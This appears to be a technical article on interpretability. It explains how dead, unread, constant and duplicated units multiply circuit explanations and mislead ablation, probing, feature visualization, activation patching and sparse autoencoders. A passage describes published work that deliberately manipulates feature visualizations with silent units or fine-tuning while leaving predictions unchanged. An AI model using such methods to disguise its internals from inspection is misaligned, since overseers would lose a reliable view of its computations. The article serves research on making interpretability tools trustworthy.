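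A larger network, trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, had the same surplus as the logic-gate networks. Its last few layers, which had three units each and a single output, contained 3,209 valid circuits. Each of these can be combined with all the earlier layers to make a valid circuit for the full network, so the full network has at least that many.

### Do inactive units raise or lower the count?

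Before running the width experiment, Méloux and colleagues suggested that a wider network might have fewer explanations if most of it were inactive. The formula above implies the opposite for circuits, since each dead unit multiplies the number that pass. Their suggestion is more plausible for interpretations, because exactly dead units add none. Such a unit has the same activity on every input, so no cutoff can separate its 0s from its 1s, and the search rejects every interpretation of a circuit that includes it.

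Unlike a dead unit, an unread unit varies with the input, so it can match a gate and add to both counts. Copies of a unit can add circuits, interpretations and mappings. A constant unit, like a dead one, can't match a gate, so if every perfect circuit needs it, the search finds no interpretation.

In practice, the number of interpretations can also rise while the number of circuits falls. Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the average number of perfect circuits per network from 52.3 to 28.6, but increased the average number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000. These figures don't show whether dead units were responsible.

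Méloux and colleagues did not separate the share of explanations due to unused units from real ambiguity between algorithms. An experiment could do so as follows:

1. Take each trained network and remove its unused units, making the repairs needed to keep every output the same.
2. Repeat both searches on the smaller network. The fall in each count is the share due to unused units.
3. Add dead, unread, constant and copied units back to the smaller network, one kind at a time, and repeat the searches to see how much each contributes.

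If the counts no longer rose with the original width after step 2, unused units would explain the increase. If they still rose, the extra live units would be creating real alternatives. Nearly unused units would be the hard cases, because removing them changes the outputs slightly.

### Does an explanation need to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that it doesn't matter if several explanations pass the test, because an explanation is good enough if it predicts the network's behaviour or helps someone control it. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations are based on different underlying entities but give the same predictions.

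The pragmatic view works well for the 48 XOR circuits as long as the inputs stay the same, because all 48 then make identical predictions. But at (−1, −1), the four options for h4 give outputs of 0, 1.5, 1.5 and 4.5. The full network outputs 4.5, so only circuits that include all of h4's connections match it. An explanation that leaves out a dead unit should therefore state the inputs on which the unit is dead.

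Méloux and colleagues object to choosing a unique explanation by preferring the smallest circuit. They argue that one extra unit is a poor reason to reject an entirely different explanation, and size didn't single out one explanation in their experiments. The objection is fair when the explanations describe different algorithms, but much weaker when the extra unit is dead on all the relevant inputs, because removing it loses nothing there. Méloux and colleagues see more promise in stricter causal criteria, which require a reason for leaving out each component. For h4, the reason would be that its sum never exceeds −0.5 on the four inputs.

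### Neuron groups in language models

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can test every subset of a small group of neurons. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, did this for groups of 12, which have 4,096 subsets each. He started from a demonstration in which researchers at the company Goodfire asked Qwen3-32B a riddle about who killed the father of *The Lion King*'s main character. Removing a group of 18 neurons changed the answer from "Scar" to "Simba", but removing 18 random neurons didn't. This showed that the group mattered, but not whether all 18 neurons were needed to change the answer.

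In his first study, Yavuz looked at how the smaller Qwen3-0.6B answered multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's margin, the difference in score between the right answer and the alternative, by 27%. Zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the selected neurons also reduced the margin on new questions, and the effect of zeroing any subset of them was almost exactly the sum of the neurons' individual effects.

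But replacing the neurons' activities with their values from other questions also had almost no effect. Disagreements like this between ablation methods are common. The activities were nearly constant, typically varying by 0.12 around a magnitude of 2.53. The neurons therefore resemble h6, the constant unit in the XOR network, which affects every output but carries no information about the input. A group of constant units can pass several standard tests without explaining how the model distinguishes one question from another.

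The second study tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on two-step questions like the riddle. Yavuz copied the activities of 12 neurons from the simpler first question (who is the main character?) into the full question. This usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", while copying random neurons never did. Usually only some of the 12 neurons were necessary.

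| Model | Questions on which the full group flipped the answer | Of these, questions with two non-overlapping subsets that each did so |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 |

The smallest subset that flipped the answer had between one and eight neurons. Non-overlapping alternatives existed for 13 of the 15 questions where the model's original margin was below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose this cutoff after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs testing on new questions.

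Two separate subsets of neurons can each be sufficient to flip the answer even if the model has only one copy of the mechanism and no unused neurons. This can happen when each neuron contributes a little, the effects add up, and the group's total effect is at least roughly twice the margin. The effects in these models were approximately additive, although a subset's effect was usually somewhat smaller than the sum of its members' effects. Small contributions from many neurons therefore explain the results at least as well as redundancy does.

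This was a pilot study, with at most 11 questions per model and neurons chosen partly for their individual effects. Yavuz identified the non-overlapping subsets from the scores and didn't check what the models wrote for each one. The study still shows that an effective group of neurons may not be the only one, even in a pretrained language model.

### Comparing networks without choosing one explanation

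If one mechanism fits many circuits, comparing two networks by picking a circuit from each can be misleading. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) instead compare families of implementations. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements either one also implements the other. Their definition of a circuit allows extra variables that don't contribute to the output, so the 48 XOR circuits would not count as rival interpretations merely because some of them include h4.

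The Congruity algorithm estimates whether two networks have equivalent interpretations without a description of either interpretation. It creates variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the mechanism unchanged. It then checks whether a network's hidden activities are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. Closeness is how well a linear transformation can turn one set of activities into the other. If the interpretations are equivalent, each result should be about equally likely, which gives a score near 1. If a network is always closer to its own variant, the score is 0.

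Sun and Toneva tested this on networks that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. They wrote six solutions by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 networks for each. Networks with the same solution had high scores. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting methods, so the score reflected broad similarities as well as exact matches.

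They also tested language models on completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit for this and Pythia models another. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

In the XOR network, the unread unit h5 records which input is on. The two-unit network doesn't record this, so a direct comparison would find a difference between the networks even though they compute XOR in the same way. Varying h5 would show that the difference doesn't matter, but only if the experimenter had already worked out that h5 was outside the circuit. Testing for congruity therefore still requires finding the circuit, although it doesn't require interpreting it.

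Sun and Toneva also prove an upper limit on how different two interpretations can be, given how similar the networks' activities are. The limit includes the spread among each interpretation's possible implementations. If the measure of spread includes the activities of unused units, they loosen the limit, and similar activities become weaker evidence of a shared mechanism.

### Weights that can change without changing the function

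Unused units also mean that many different weights can give the same function. In the six-unit XOR network, all of these changes leave the four outputs as they were:

- The outgoing weight of h4 can take any value. Its incoming weights and bias can change too, provided its sum stays at or below zero on the four inputs.
- The incoming weights and bias of h5 can take any values while its outgoing weight is zero.
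- The activity c of h6, its outgoing weight a and the output bias d can all change, provided that ac + d = 0.
- The outgoing weights of h1 and h3 can be any two numbers that add up to 1.

Two networks could therefore have very different weights for reasons that have nothing to do with how they compute XOR.

Sussmann's 1992 conditions identify exactly which one-hidden-layer tanh networks allow small weight changes that preserve the function. A network is reducible if it has an unread unit, a constant unit or a redundant pair of units. If a network is not reducible, the only other weights that give the same function come from reordering the units or from reversing the signs of a unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight together. With h hidden units, this gives 2^h × h! equivalent settings, which is 8 for two units and 46,080 for six. These settings are isolated points, so no small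 change to the weights preserves the function.

In a reducible network, by contrast, all equivalent settings form one connected set, as Farrugia-Roberts (2023) shows in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*. A path of straight segments connects any two of these settings, and the function stays the same along the whole path. If half of the hidden units or fewer can compute the function, seven segments are always enough.

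An unused unit allows a computation to move continuously from one unit to another while the network's function stays fixed. Suppose unit 1 is live and unit 2 has zero weights and bias. We can first change unit 2's incoming weight and bias to match unit 1's, then gradually move unit 1's outgoing weight to unit 2. Neither step changes the function, and by the end unit 2 has fully replaced unit 1.

In tanh networks, reducible settings have probability zero under random weights, since they require exact zeros or exact matches. Farrugia-Roberts argues that they may still matter because trained weights aren't random. Weight decay, for example, pushes some units towards zero and others towards being copies of each other.

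### Hidden symmetries in ReLU networks

Dead ReLU units don't require such coincidences. The largest sum inside h4 on the four inputs is −0.5, so any small enough change to its weights leaves it dead. The same can be true of a unit in a later layer that is dead on every real input.

Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, study when this kind of freedom exists. Reordering the units in a layer never changes a ReLU network's function, and neither does the rescaling of a unit's weights that weight decay exploits. Other changes that preserve the function are hidden symmetries. The paper describes four sources:

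- A unit never fires and continues not to fire after small changes to its weights.
- Two units in adjacent layers are never active together. The weight between them then has no effect, because either the first unit sends nothing or the second outputs zero anyway.
- A later layer flattens distinctions made by earlier ones, which removes the effect of some earlier weights.
- The activities of a layer all lie in a smaller subspace, for example because two units are copies. Units in the next layer can then have different incoming weights and still receive the same sums.

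Only the first of these requires a dead unit. In the second, the connection is useless but both units it joins can be live, so a list of unused units can miss unused connections.

Grigsby and colleagues looked for hidden symmetries in randomly initialized networks by measuring functional dimension, the number of independent ways small weight changes can alter the function. They tested 5,000 networks of each shape, with as many inputs as units per layer. The table shows the share that reached the maximum, where rescaling is the only way to change the weights continuously without changing the function.

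| Units per layer | Three hidden layers | Five hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 1% |
| 10 | 48% | 3% |
| 15 | 66% | 5% |

Free weights were therefore common before training began, especially in deeper networks. Greater width helped only when the number of inputs also increased. With inputs fixed at five, wider networks reached the maximum slightly less often.

In some of these experiments, the functional dimensions clustered at values about one layer width apart, which dead units in the last hidden layer could explain. Grigsby and colleagues argue that this spacing is evidence against dead units, since losing a unit's incoming and outgoing weights should lower the dimension by about twice the width. But their networks had only one output, so a unit in the last hidden layer has only one outgoing weight, and its death lowers the dimension by the width plus one.

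### Freedom without unused units

Removing every unused unit doesn't guarantee unique weights. Grillo and Montúfar (2026) prove in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* that in some regions of weight space, networks have no removable units, yet their weights can change continuously without changing the function. They also prove that if the input and every hidden layer have a width of at least two, there is a region where a network's function determines its weights, up to reordering and rescaling.

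Even one hidden layer can have ambiguities that no unused unit explains. For any inputs x1 and x2,

ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) + ReLU(−x1 − x2) = ReLU(−x1) + ReLU(−x2) + ReLU(x1 + x2)

because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, and the three resulting terms cancel. Each side uses three units, and all three are necessary, but every unit on one side responds to the opposite half of the input space from its counterpart on the other. *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) deals with one-hidden-layer networks in general. In deeper networks, some symmetries involve three or more layers at once, according to *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026), so examining one layer at a time can't find them all.

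Testing on only a few inputs lets even more explanations pass. In the two-unit XOR network, h2 has incoming weights of 1 and a bias of −1. If both weights were any number w ≥ 1 and the bias were 1 − 2w, h2 would still output 1 at (1, 1) and zero on the other three inputs. The four answers therefore don't determine the units' weights, even though both units are live.

### What input-output queries can't recover

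Some methods reconstruct a ReLU network's weights by choosing inputs and observing the outputs. Grigsby and colleagues describe how these methods use the bends in the network's function, which occur where a unit's sum crosses zero. The position of a bend gives the unit's incoming weights and bias, up to rescaling, and its sharpness gives the unit's strength.

These methods can't recover a unit that is dead on the whole query domain. If two networks differ only in that unit's weights, and the unit is dead in both, they give the same answer to every query in the domain. Any method that uses only the answers must therefore give the same result for both networks, and that result can't be right for both. More queries, or a better way of choosing them, wouldn't help. The same argument applies to an unread unit.

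The bend from h4 lies along the line x1 + x2 = −0.5, outside the square of inputs between 0 and 1, so only queries outside the square can detect it. Queries over the whole plane reveal just three bends in the six-unit network. Units h2 and h4 produce one each, and h1 and h3 share the third, which shows their combined outgoing weight but not how they divide it. The unread unit h5 and the constant unit h6 produce none. A perfect reconstruction of the function on the whole plane would therefore have three hidden units instead of six.

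## How unused units mislead particular interpretability tools

Researchers who inspect a network's internals can see the units that input-output queries miss, but their tools can make an unused unit look useful. Different tools give misleading results for different kinds of unit, so the right precaution depends on the tool.

### Ablation and the constant unit

The result of an ablation depends on whether the experimenter replaces the unit's activity with zero, its mean or its value on another random input (resample ablation). The table gives the mean squared change in the output of the six-unit XOR network over the four inputs.

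| Unit | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| h2 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| h3 (copy of h1) | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| h4 (dead) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| h5 (unread) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| h6 (constant) | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |

Zero ablation ranks h6 above h1, because setting h6 to zero lowers every output by 0.7. Mean ablation of h6 changes nothing, because its activity is always 1 and therefore equal to its mean.

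*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes the same difference for attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text. Zero ablation removes both a head's average output and its variation around that average, while mean ablation removes only the variation. The paper still uses zero ablation, to measure the effect of switching off a group of heads completely. That is a legitimate use, and by that standard the XOR network needs h6 unless someone also corrects the output bias.

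The choice between zero and mean ablation matters more in some language models than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared how much the two methods reduced accuracy on tests of grammar. In the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, average activities were close to zero, and the two sets of results correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. In GPT-2, where averages are often well away from zero, the correlation was only 0.541.

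Zero ablation can also make circuits larger. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that circuits needed more components under zero ablation than under mean ablation to maintain good performance. The XOR network shows one way this can happen. Under zero ablation, all 48 of its perfect circuits contain h6, because leaving h6 out sets it to zero. Setting omitted units to their means instead makes h6 optional and raises the number of perfect circuits to 64.

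*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value for a component and repeats its main tests with mean ablation, which is a sensible check. But *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) found that mean ablation gave more variable results than zero ablation in reward models, which score language models' answers.

### Deletion and spoofing

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways that ablation does damage: deletion, which removes information the component carried about the input, and spoofing, which gives later parts of the network a misleading value. Unit h6 carries no information about the input, so the whole drop of 0.7 comes from spoofing.

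Optimal ablation replaces a component with the constant that gives the lowest average loss. No replacement chosen independently of the input can do better, because the expected loss of a random replacement is an average of the losses from different constants, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member. Any extra loss from zero, mean or resample ablation is therefore spoofing.

In the XOR network, the best constant for each unit is its mean, because the units feed directly into the output and the table uses squared error. The mean may not be best when later layers are nonlinear, so Li and Janson start from it and search for a better constant by gradient descent.

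They tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences like the one about John and Mary, ablating one attention head or one MLP layer (a layer of hidden units between attention layers) at a time. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. So most of the damage measured by the usual methods was spoofing, at least for this model and task.

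Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, 2024) compared ablation methods on four transformers by applying them to random sets of neurons in the attention layers. They added peak ablation, which sets a neuron to its most common value. The table shows the percentage of top predictions that were correct after they ablated half of the neurons.

| Method | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B | ViT (images) | RoBERTa |
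|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 55.1 | 60.1 | 80.3 | 73.0 |
| Peak | 44.5 | 51.3 | 47.7 | 52.6 |
| Mean | 42.4 | 49.7 | 48.7 | 51.1 |
| Zero | 41.8 | 48.0 | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| Resample, best variant | 29.9 | 27.0 | 39.3 | 24.8 |

Peak, mean and zero ablation gave similar results, which is unsurprising because most of these neurons had activities centred on zero. Their ranking also changed with the fraction of neurons ablated. At 90%, RoBERTa did better under zero ablation (11.2%) than under peak ablation (6.4%). Resampling did much worse at 50%, but it was harsher than the resampling in the XOR table because its replacement activities came from random characters, random tokens, generated text or random pixels, not from other examples in the dataset.

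We can infer little about individual neurons from these averages. A minority had activities centred away from zero, and the choice of method could determine whether an explanation includes them.

### Ablation and copies

No choice of replacement value solves the problem of redundant units. In the XOR network, h1 scores 0.125 even under optimal ablation, because the method holds the rest of the network fixed, so h3 can't replace h1.

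A better test is to remove the unit, refit the outgoing weights of the remaining units, and then measure the error. Refitting brings the error to zero when only h1 is removed, but it can't when h3 is removed too, because the other four units have the same activities at (0, 0) and (0, 1), where the correct answers differ.

### Probing and the unread unit

A probe is a separate classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property from a network's activations. It can draw on a unit whose output the rest of the network ignores as easily as one whose output the network uses.

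A linear probe trained on the hidden layer of the six-unit XOR network can recover x1 for all four inputs, because h5 equals x1 on all of them. Without h5, the hidden activities at (0, 1) and (1, 0) are identical, so the best probe gets three out of four. A probe given only the weighted sum that reaches the output gets two out of four, which is no better than guessing.

The score of three out of four is still above chance because the sum of the inputs is correlated with x1. The network computes XOR from that sum and never needs x1 separately. Dead and constant units can't raise a probe's score, because they don't vary on these inputs. Copies don't raise it either, but a probe can divide its weight between them in any proportion, so its weights don't show which copy matters.

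In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether probes find properties that a network had no reason to learn. They trained sentence encoders, which turn sentences into vectors, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One training set contained only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. The comparison set was the same size but had mixed tenses.

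Probes recovered tense about equally well after past-tense training and after mixed training. Across four encoders, accuracy was 78% to 83% with past-tense training and 80% to 83% with mixed training, where guessing would give 50%. Probes for whether the subject or object was singular gave similar results.

Much of this information came from the pretrained word embeddings (vectors for individual words) that the encoders started with. In a separate comparison on the full training set, starting from random embeddings lowered the accuracy for tense from 75–84% to 60–63%, which is still above chance. In synthetic tasks, encoders even retained properties that the researchers had distributed as random noise.

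The experiment shows that a probe's accuracy is poor evidence that a property is useful for the task. It doesn't show that tense had no effect on the trained classifiers' outputs. A network trained only on the past tense could still produce different outputs for the present tense, perhaps in unhelpful ways.

A researcher can rule out unread information in a single layer by probing only the combinations of activities that the next layer's weights pick up. This would have exposed h5. Later layers may still discard information that the next layer receives, so the stronger test is to change the property inside the network and see whether the output changes.

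### Activating examples

Another common way to interpret a unit is to collect the inputs that activate it most. This can mislead because it also works well on unread units. For example, h5 activates only on (1, 0) and (1, 1), so "the first input is on" describes it perfectly, but that description doesn't help explain the output.

Morcos and Barrett (2018), in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, warned against assuming that a unit is important because it is easy to describe. They deleted units from image classifiers and found little relationship between how selective a unit was and how much deleting it hurt performance. Units that responded only to cats, for example, were no more important than units with no obvious preference.

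A dead unit outputs zero on every input, so software that always displays a unit's top ten images will display ten arbitrary ones. A simple precaution is to display the activations next to the images. Automated explanation scores leave out dead latents because they have no activating examples.

### Synthetic images of dead units

Feature visualization optimizes an input to activate a unit strongly, instead of searching a dataset for one. It can produce an image even for a unit that never fires on real data. With inputs limited to between −1 and 1, h4 reaches its highest activation, 1.5, at (−1, −1).

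Limiting the optimizer to the range of the data doesn't always help. h4 outputs zero for all inputs between 0 and 1, but an optimizer that maximizes its pre-activation will still return (0, 0). A researcher might then naturally describe h4 as a detector for the absence of both inputs, although it outputs zero there too.

Dead units can also corrupt the visualization of a live unit. Suppose a live unit computes k = h1 + 10·h4, where h4 is dead. On the four XOR inputs, h4 is 0, so k equals h1. When inputs can range from −1 to 1, h1 is highest at (1, 1), where it reaches 2, but k reaches 15 at (−1, −1). The synthetic input that maximizes k is therefore the opposite of the real inputs that activate it.

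Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, did essentially this to ResNet-50, an image classifier. They added a silent unit, meaning one that never activates on the training set, to each of the 512 units in a layer:

new activity = y + ReLU(filter(x) + b)

Here y is the original unit's activity. The added filter combines the original filter with a strong perturbation at right angles to it, and the bias b is negative enough to keep the second term at zero on natural images. Synthetic images usually excite units far more than natural ones do, so optimization raises the second term above zero and the added filter dominates the result.

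All 512 units then produced nearly identical synthetic images, with no change in accuracy. The altered network also made the same predictions as the original on all 10,000 images in a second test set and all 5,878 images in another set with entirely different classes. An adversarially trained network, which is harder to fool with small image changes, was only slightly more difficult to manipulate, and its accuracy fell from 63.92% to 63.78%.

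This was sabotage, so it doesn't show how often dead units distort the visualizations of ordinary networks. Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unmodified Inception-V1 classifier, comparing the activations produced by natural images of a class with those produced by synthetic images for the same class. Through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the two sets of activations were about as dissimilar as those produced by natural images of unrelated classes.

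That is a serious problem for feature visualization, but dead units may not be the cause. Live units responding in unusual combinations could produce the same result. Counting the units that fire on synthetic images but never on natural ones would help distinguish between the two explanations.

Geirhos and colleagues also prove that knowing where a function reaches its maximum and minimum isn't enough, in general, to predict which of the two its value on a new input will be closer to. This is a worst-case result, so visualizations of particular networks may still be useful. They recommend using synthetic images to suggest hypotheses rather than confirm them, and always looking at dataset examples too.

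Later work has weakened that second safeguard against deliberate manipulation. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) changed the natural and synthetic images for a layer's channels together with no practical loss of performance. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) notes that added blocks of silent units are easy to spot by inspecting the architecture, and it manipulates visualizations by fine-tuning the existing weights instead. In networks nobody has tampered with, checking whether the unit ever fires on real data still catches the simplest error.

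### Patching along a direction

Activation patching, which Yavuz used on questions like the *Lion King* riddle, copies activations from a run on a source input into a run on a target input. If the answer changes to match the source input, the patched activations seem to carry the relevant information.

Many features correspond to directions, which are weighted combinations of units, so researchers often patch only along a direction v of length 1:

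patched activities = h_target + (v·h_source − v·h_target) v

This patch changes only the component of the target's activations along v. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that such a patch can work by activating a pathway that the network doesn't normally use.

The effect needs only two hidden units. One is unread: its activity u equals the input x, but its outgoing weight is zero. The other is dead: its activity d is zero on every input, but its outgoing weight is 2. The network's output is 2d, which is always zero. Now patch from x = 5 into x = 1 along the direction halfway between the two units, v = (1/√2, 1/√2):

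1. The source activities (u, d) are (5, 0), and the target activities are (1, 0).
2. Their projections on v are 5/√2 and 1/√2, which differ by 4/√2.
3. Adding 4/√2 times v to the target adds 2 to each unit, which gives (3, 2).
4. The output is now 2 × 2 = 4.

The patch changed the output entirely through the dead unit, even though the two inputs differ only in the unread unit. Patching either unit alone leaves the output at zero, as does patching both in full, since that gives (5, 0).

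Makelov and colleagues' own example has a third unit, which also equals x and has an outgoing weight of 1, so the network outputs x. The same patch changes the output from 1 to 5, as if the network had received the source input, although the third unit still holds 1.

In the XOR network, h5 and h4 are such a pair. Patching along the direction halfway between them, from (1, 0) into (0, 0), raises h4 to 0.5 and the output from 0 to 1.5. The reverse patch lowers the output from 1 to −0.5. With the 0.4 cutoff, both answers flip correctly, so the direction appears to store x1. Patching from (1, 1) into (0, 1) shows that this is wrong, because the output rises to 2.5 when the answer should change to 0.

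### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 small, again on sentences like the one about John and Mary. Some attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers use this signal to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them, but earlier work had found that it contributes little.

A layer like this has unread directions even if every unit is read. Its 3,072 units write to only 768 numbers in the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, so at least 2,304 independent directions, three quarters of the total, have no effect on what the layer writes.

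The researchers used gradient descent to find the direction whose patch best switched the name's position. They measured how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of 0% means the preference did not change, and a reduction above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| Patch | Reduction in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
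| MLP direction without its unread part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual-stream direction without its unread part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction behaves like the toy example. Most of its effect depends on a part that the layer's output weights discard, and patching the whole layer doesn't reproduce the effect. The result also held on names and sentence templates that the search hadn't used, so a held-out test doesn't always catch the error. For the residual stream, "unread" means unread by three later heads that select the name, because later components together read every direction.

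The researchers still found a direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, and its effect was even stronger. This is strong evidence that a successful patch doesn't require the layer to have learned anything about the task.

They found similar directions for facts in the larger GPT2-XL. One patch could make the model complete a sentence about the Eiffel Tower with "Rome", but the effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that the rest of the model doesn't read. They argue that some methods for editing a fact work even in layers that don't seem to store it because an edit only has to create a pathway to the new answer.

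Makelov and colleagues recommend patching the residual stream, which all information at a given position must pass through, and checking what a direction does beyond its effect on the final answer. In an MLP layer, researchers can also remove the direction's unread part and patch the whole layer for comparison.

### The reply by Wu and colleagues

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these results illusions. Several of them developed the search method that Makelov and colleagues used, so they have a stake in the question, but some of their criticisms are sound.

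One objection is that removing the unread part can also make a correct direction look wrong. In the three-unit network, the third unit carries the signal. The output reads only the combination 2d plus the third unit's activity, so most of the third unit's direction counts as unread. When Wu and colleagues remove that part, only 20% of the effect remains, so patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5.

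That figure depends on the length of the patching vector. Removing the unread part leaves a vector shorter than 1, and Wu and colleagues patch with it at that length. They state that rescaling would make matters worse, but in this network, rescaling the vector to length 1, as patching along a direction requires, restores the whole effect and returns the output to 5.

Their broader point still holds, because the misleading direction also gives 5 after rescaling. With a single output, the part of any direction that affects the output always points the same way. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the correct one, so neither version of the test can tell which direction is correct here. The test should work better in a layer with 768 outputs, but it isn't proof on its own.

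Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of the answers, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to the same task, so a component that shifts the preference halfway can still be important. Both measures are reasonable for different purposes. The 46.7% shows that the patch has an effect, even though it seldom changes the answer.

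The criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and evaluated it on the same pair, so we may learn nothing from it about how the model recalls facts in general.

The deeper disagreement is about what counts as part of a network's computation. The two-unit network can also be described as containing two signals that cancel out, one along u + d and one along u − d. Both vary with x, and the output depends on their difference, which is always zero. A patch along one of them makes the difference nonzero and so changes the output. Wu and colleagues regard such structure as a real property of distributed representations that interpretability methods ought to find.

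Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is mathematically possible, and that rotating the toy network's hidden layer makes the misleading direction look like the correct one. But they think it is unlikely to describe real models, because strong signals would have to cancel almost exactly in many layers, and because the result with random weights suggests that such pairs of directions exist whether or not a layer has a role in the task.

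The two sides agree on more than the papers' titles suggest. Both expect directions like this to be common in MLP layers. Wu and colleagues also reproduced the main contrast in layer 8, flipping about 70% of answers through the residual stream and 4% through the MLP. They concluded that the MLP's activations contain hardly any information about the name's position.

Makelov and colleagues' warning is the more useful one for someone who wants to know how a network computes its ordinary answers. In the two-unit network, d is zero on every input, so no ordinary answer depends on it. The patch shows what the network could be made to do, which may be what someone trying to control the network wants to know.

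### Reading the weights

The oldest approach is to read a network's weights and assume the large ones matter. This handles unread units correctly but fails on dead ones such as h4, whose outgoing weight is 3.

Outgoing weights aren't comparable even between live units, because rescaling a ReLU unit changes them without changing the network's function. A more useful number is the size of the outgoing weight times the standard deviation of the unit's activity on the stated inputs. This gives 0.87 for h2, 0.35 each for h1 and h3, and zero for the dead, unread and constant units. (The square of this number is the mean-ablation score in the first table.)

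Duplicate units still need separate treatment. In the version of the network where h1 and h3 have outgoing weights of 5.5 and −4.5, their scores rise to 3.9 and 3.2, well above h2's. Merging them before scoring leaves a single unit with an outgoing weight of 1 and a score of 0.71.

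## Dead latents in sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are an alternative to reading a network one unit at a time, but they are also networks with one hidden layer, and many of their latents may never fire.

### Two ways for a latent to die

Let x be the list of activations that an autoencoder has to rebuild. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used this design:

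z = W_enc(x − b) + c

f = ReLU(z)

x̂ = W_dec f + b

Each row of W_enc holds one latent's incoming weights, and c holds the latents' biases. Each column of W_dec is a latent's direction, the pattern the latent adds to the output when it fires. The autoencoder subtracts the shared bias b from the input and adds it back at the end. Training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ, where the second term discourages latents from firing. The set of latents is called the dictionary, and the latents usually far outnumber the entries of x.

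*Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) replaces the penalty with a TopK activation function, which keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero.

A latent in a TopK autoencoder can die in two ways. Its pre-activation may be negative on every input, as with an ordinary dead ReLU unit, or it may be positive on some inputs but never among the k largest. Either way, the latent's weights get no gradient from the reconstruction error.

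### Resampling in a one-layer transformer

Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with a single MLP layer of 512 ReLU units. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion samples of that layer's activations, and examined one with 4,096 latents most closely.

Some latents stopped firing during training, so the researchers reset them. At steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, they looked for latents that hadn't fired in the previous 12,500 steps, or about 100 million samples. They gave each one a new direction, copied from an input chosen with probability proportional to the square of its loss, which favored inputs that the autoencoder reconstructed badly. The new incoming weights pointed the same way but were a fifth as long as the average live latent's, so that the latent would fire weakly at first and not disrupt the others.

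This procedure, called resampling, gave a lower loss and more latents that looked interpretable than either doing nothing or drawing new random weights. But it ended after the first tenth of the million training steps, so latents that died later were not resampled. In the finished dictionary, 168 of the 4,096 latents fired on none of 100 million examples.

### Latents that almost never fire

Another 292 latents in that dictionary fired on fewer than one example in a million. In many of the autoencoders, the histogram of firing rates had two peaks, which in one case were at about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. Bricken and colleagues called the group that fired less often the ultralow density cluster. They report, from informal inspection, that almost none of its latents were interpretable, while almost all of the others were. With longer training, more of these rare latents stopped firing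 entirely, so the number of dead latents understates how many are useless.

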